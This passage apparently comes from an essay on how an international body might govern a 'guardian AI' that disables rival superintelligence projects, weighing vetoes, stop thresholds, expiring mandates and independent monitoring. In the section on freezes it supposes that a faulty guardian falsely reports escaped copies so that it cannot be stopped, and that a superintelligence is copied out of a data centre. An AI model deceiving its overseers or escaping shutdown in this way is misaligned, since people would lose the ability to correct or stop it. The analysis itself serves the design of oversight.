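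The leader is therefore the government most likely to insist on a veto, and the one whose participation matters most. But if the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%, the leader accepts a 26% risk of being ruined. These invented numbers show why fear of AI might do more than a clever voting rule to make a leading power give up its veto. Aarne and Petrie add that states might accept being outvoted if none of them could tell in advance which would be in the minority. That favours reaching an agreement before anyone is clearly ahead.

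Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, defends founding a renewed UN under a new charter without waiting for every power to be convinced. Sceptical powers could stay out at first and join later, as some American states did with the US Constitution. This might work for an organisation that can be useful without them, but a guardian AI would have to either enforce its prohibitions on the sceptics from the first day or leave alone the powers most likely to build a rival AI. Forethought warns that states outside a project that could become a world government might bomb the project or steal its AI model.

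A weaker veto might be negotiable. Evatt proposed in 1945 that it should take three vetoes to defeat a motion. In today's Council, this would raise the share of possible vote combinations that pass a proposal from 2.6% to 24.1%. Two permanent members acting together, such as Russia and China or the United States and Britain, could no longer protect a project in either of their countries.

A veto could also expire. The UN Charter provided for a conference to review its rules, but the one governments scheduled for 1955 never took place. Forethought's draft treaty similarly requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A great power could let such a deadline pass, as happened in 1955. But if the guardian AI's instructions told it to ignore vetoes after a certain date, the holders would need a vote to extend them. A great power would therefore treat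 the expiry date as a real concession and might refuse it.

### Minutes to decide, one source of evidence, one host

A guardian AI might need a decision within minutes, and no existing body could decide that fast. It is unclear how often this would happen. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought it not particularly plausible that a government that broke an agreement could gain a decisive advantage within hours. A hidden project needs months to collect chips and train a system, so a competent guardian should usually find it early.

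For the remaining cases, members could set conditions for their votes before an emergency. A government might file an instruction to vote yes if inspectors had confirmed an unregistered cluster above a certain size and the guardian proposed only to cut the cluster's power. But the guardian would have to judge whether the conditions were met, which leads to a more serious problem.

Members would probably have to rely on the guardian AI's own account of what was in the data centre. Voting can correct individual errors only if members judge the evidence independently. If each of fifteen members independently had a 70% chance of judging it correctly, a simple majority would be right 95% of the time. If all fifteen believed the same report, and that report was right 70% of the time, the majority would also be right only 70% of the time. Raising the threshold to two thirds or unanimity would not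 help, because all the members would make the same mistake.

The governing body would therefore need a second source of evidence more than a stricter voting rule. The great powers have intelligence agencies that could provide one, but most small states do not, so members with equal votes would differ greatly in what they knew. Aarne and Petrie suggest a safeguard for chips in which two blocs that distrust each other would each build a security processor, and the chip would work only if both processors gave the same output. The guardian could likewise be barred from acting unless two separately built monitoring systems agreed. But a bloc that was hiding a project could tamper with its own system so that it never confirmed anything, and thereby regain a veto that the voting rule had denied it.

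Finally, the country that hosts the guardian AI's computers might ignore the vote. If it could make the system obey its own officials, the host would decide alone under every voting rule in the table. The divided weights and kill switches that MacAskill proposes would make this harder. Requiring enough members to sign each order cryptographically would also protect the guardian against forged orders, but not against a host that altered the guardian itself.

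A host with a veto would be especially dangerous. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly discovers how to break the restrictions on its own chips, then refuses to sign the update that would repair them, so that it alone escapes the rules. A host that found a flaw in the guardian AI's obedience could likewise veto the repair. Members should at least not be able to veto security repairs, though somebody would have to decide what counted as a repair.

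### Easy to stop, hard to authorise

Requiring many votes to authorise an action and few to stop it can limit the damage from a faulty guardian AI, but the two thresholds interact. The table assumes a body of fifteen members who all vote and have no vetoes.

| Votes needed for a stop order | Members who must accept the action for it to continue | Allies that a violator on the body needs |
|---|---|---|
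| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 |

If an authorisation needs ten votes, a stop threshold of six changes nothing unless a member changes their mind, because six opponents could already have blocked the authorisation. With a stop threshold of four, ten members can authorise an action and the other five can immediately stop it, so an authorisation effectively needs twelve votes.

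A low stop threshold would let a violator's friends protect it. Four governments that wanted the Russian project to survive could halt the guardian each time it approached the data centre. Barring the host from voting would not solve this, because its friends could still vote. In 1943 American planners wanted parties to a dispute to abstain even when the Council voted on force, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected to have few friends there. A country with several friends would lose very little by accepting the rule.

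A better answer is to limit what an easily obtained stop order does. It could make the guardian stop dismantling the data centre but keep the computers switched off while human inspectors looked inside. An ally could then save the equipment if the report was mistaken, without giving the engineers time to finish. The order would lapse after a few days unless a majority extended it, and nobody could issue a second one on the same grounds. A weather service would still suffer for a few days, but much less than if it lost its computers for good.

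A freeze works only while the danger is confined to the building. If the engineers have already finished a superintelligence and copied it elsewhere, switching off the computers won't stop the copies, and a pause might give them time to spread. The founders might require a majority to stop the guardian only when it reports that copies have escaped. But a faulty guardian trying to avoid being stopped would then have a reason to make that report.

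Switching the guardian off is also different from stopping one action, and Aarne and Petrie's discussion of expiring rules suggests a procedure for it. On their chips, each set of rules would last perhaps three months. If the states could not agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them than a replacement requires could extend the old rules. Without such an extension, the chips would lock down, and any state with a veto could threaten to let that happen unless the others met its demands.

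A guardian AI's authority could likewise expire every three months unless, say, a third of the members voted to renew it, while changing its mandate would need two thirds. Opponents could then switch it off only if more than two thirds of the members refused to renew, so a violator and a few allies could not do so. But a third of the members could keep a faulty guardian running even if all the others objected. A high renewal threshold would instead let a minority demand concessions by threatening to block renewal.

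Aarne and Petrie would soften an expiry by having the chips fall back on a basic set of rules that always permits small computations. A guardian AI whose mandate lapsed might similarly keep watching for rival superintelligences but lose the power to disable anything. Members who distrusted it would have less to fear, and a violator would gain less than if the guardian shut down completely, because the guardian would still warn the violator's neighbours. Those neighbours would then have to act on the warnings themselves, as governments do now when the IAEA Board finds a state in breach.
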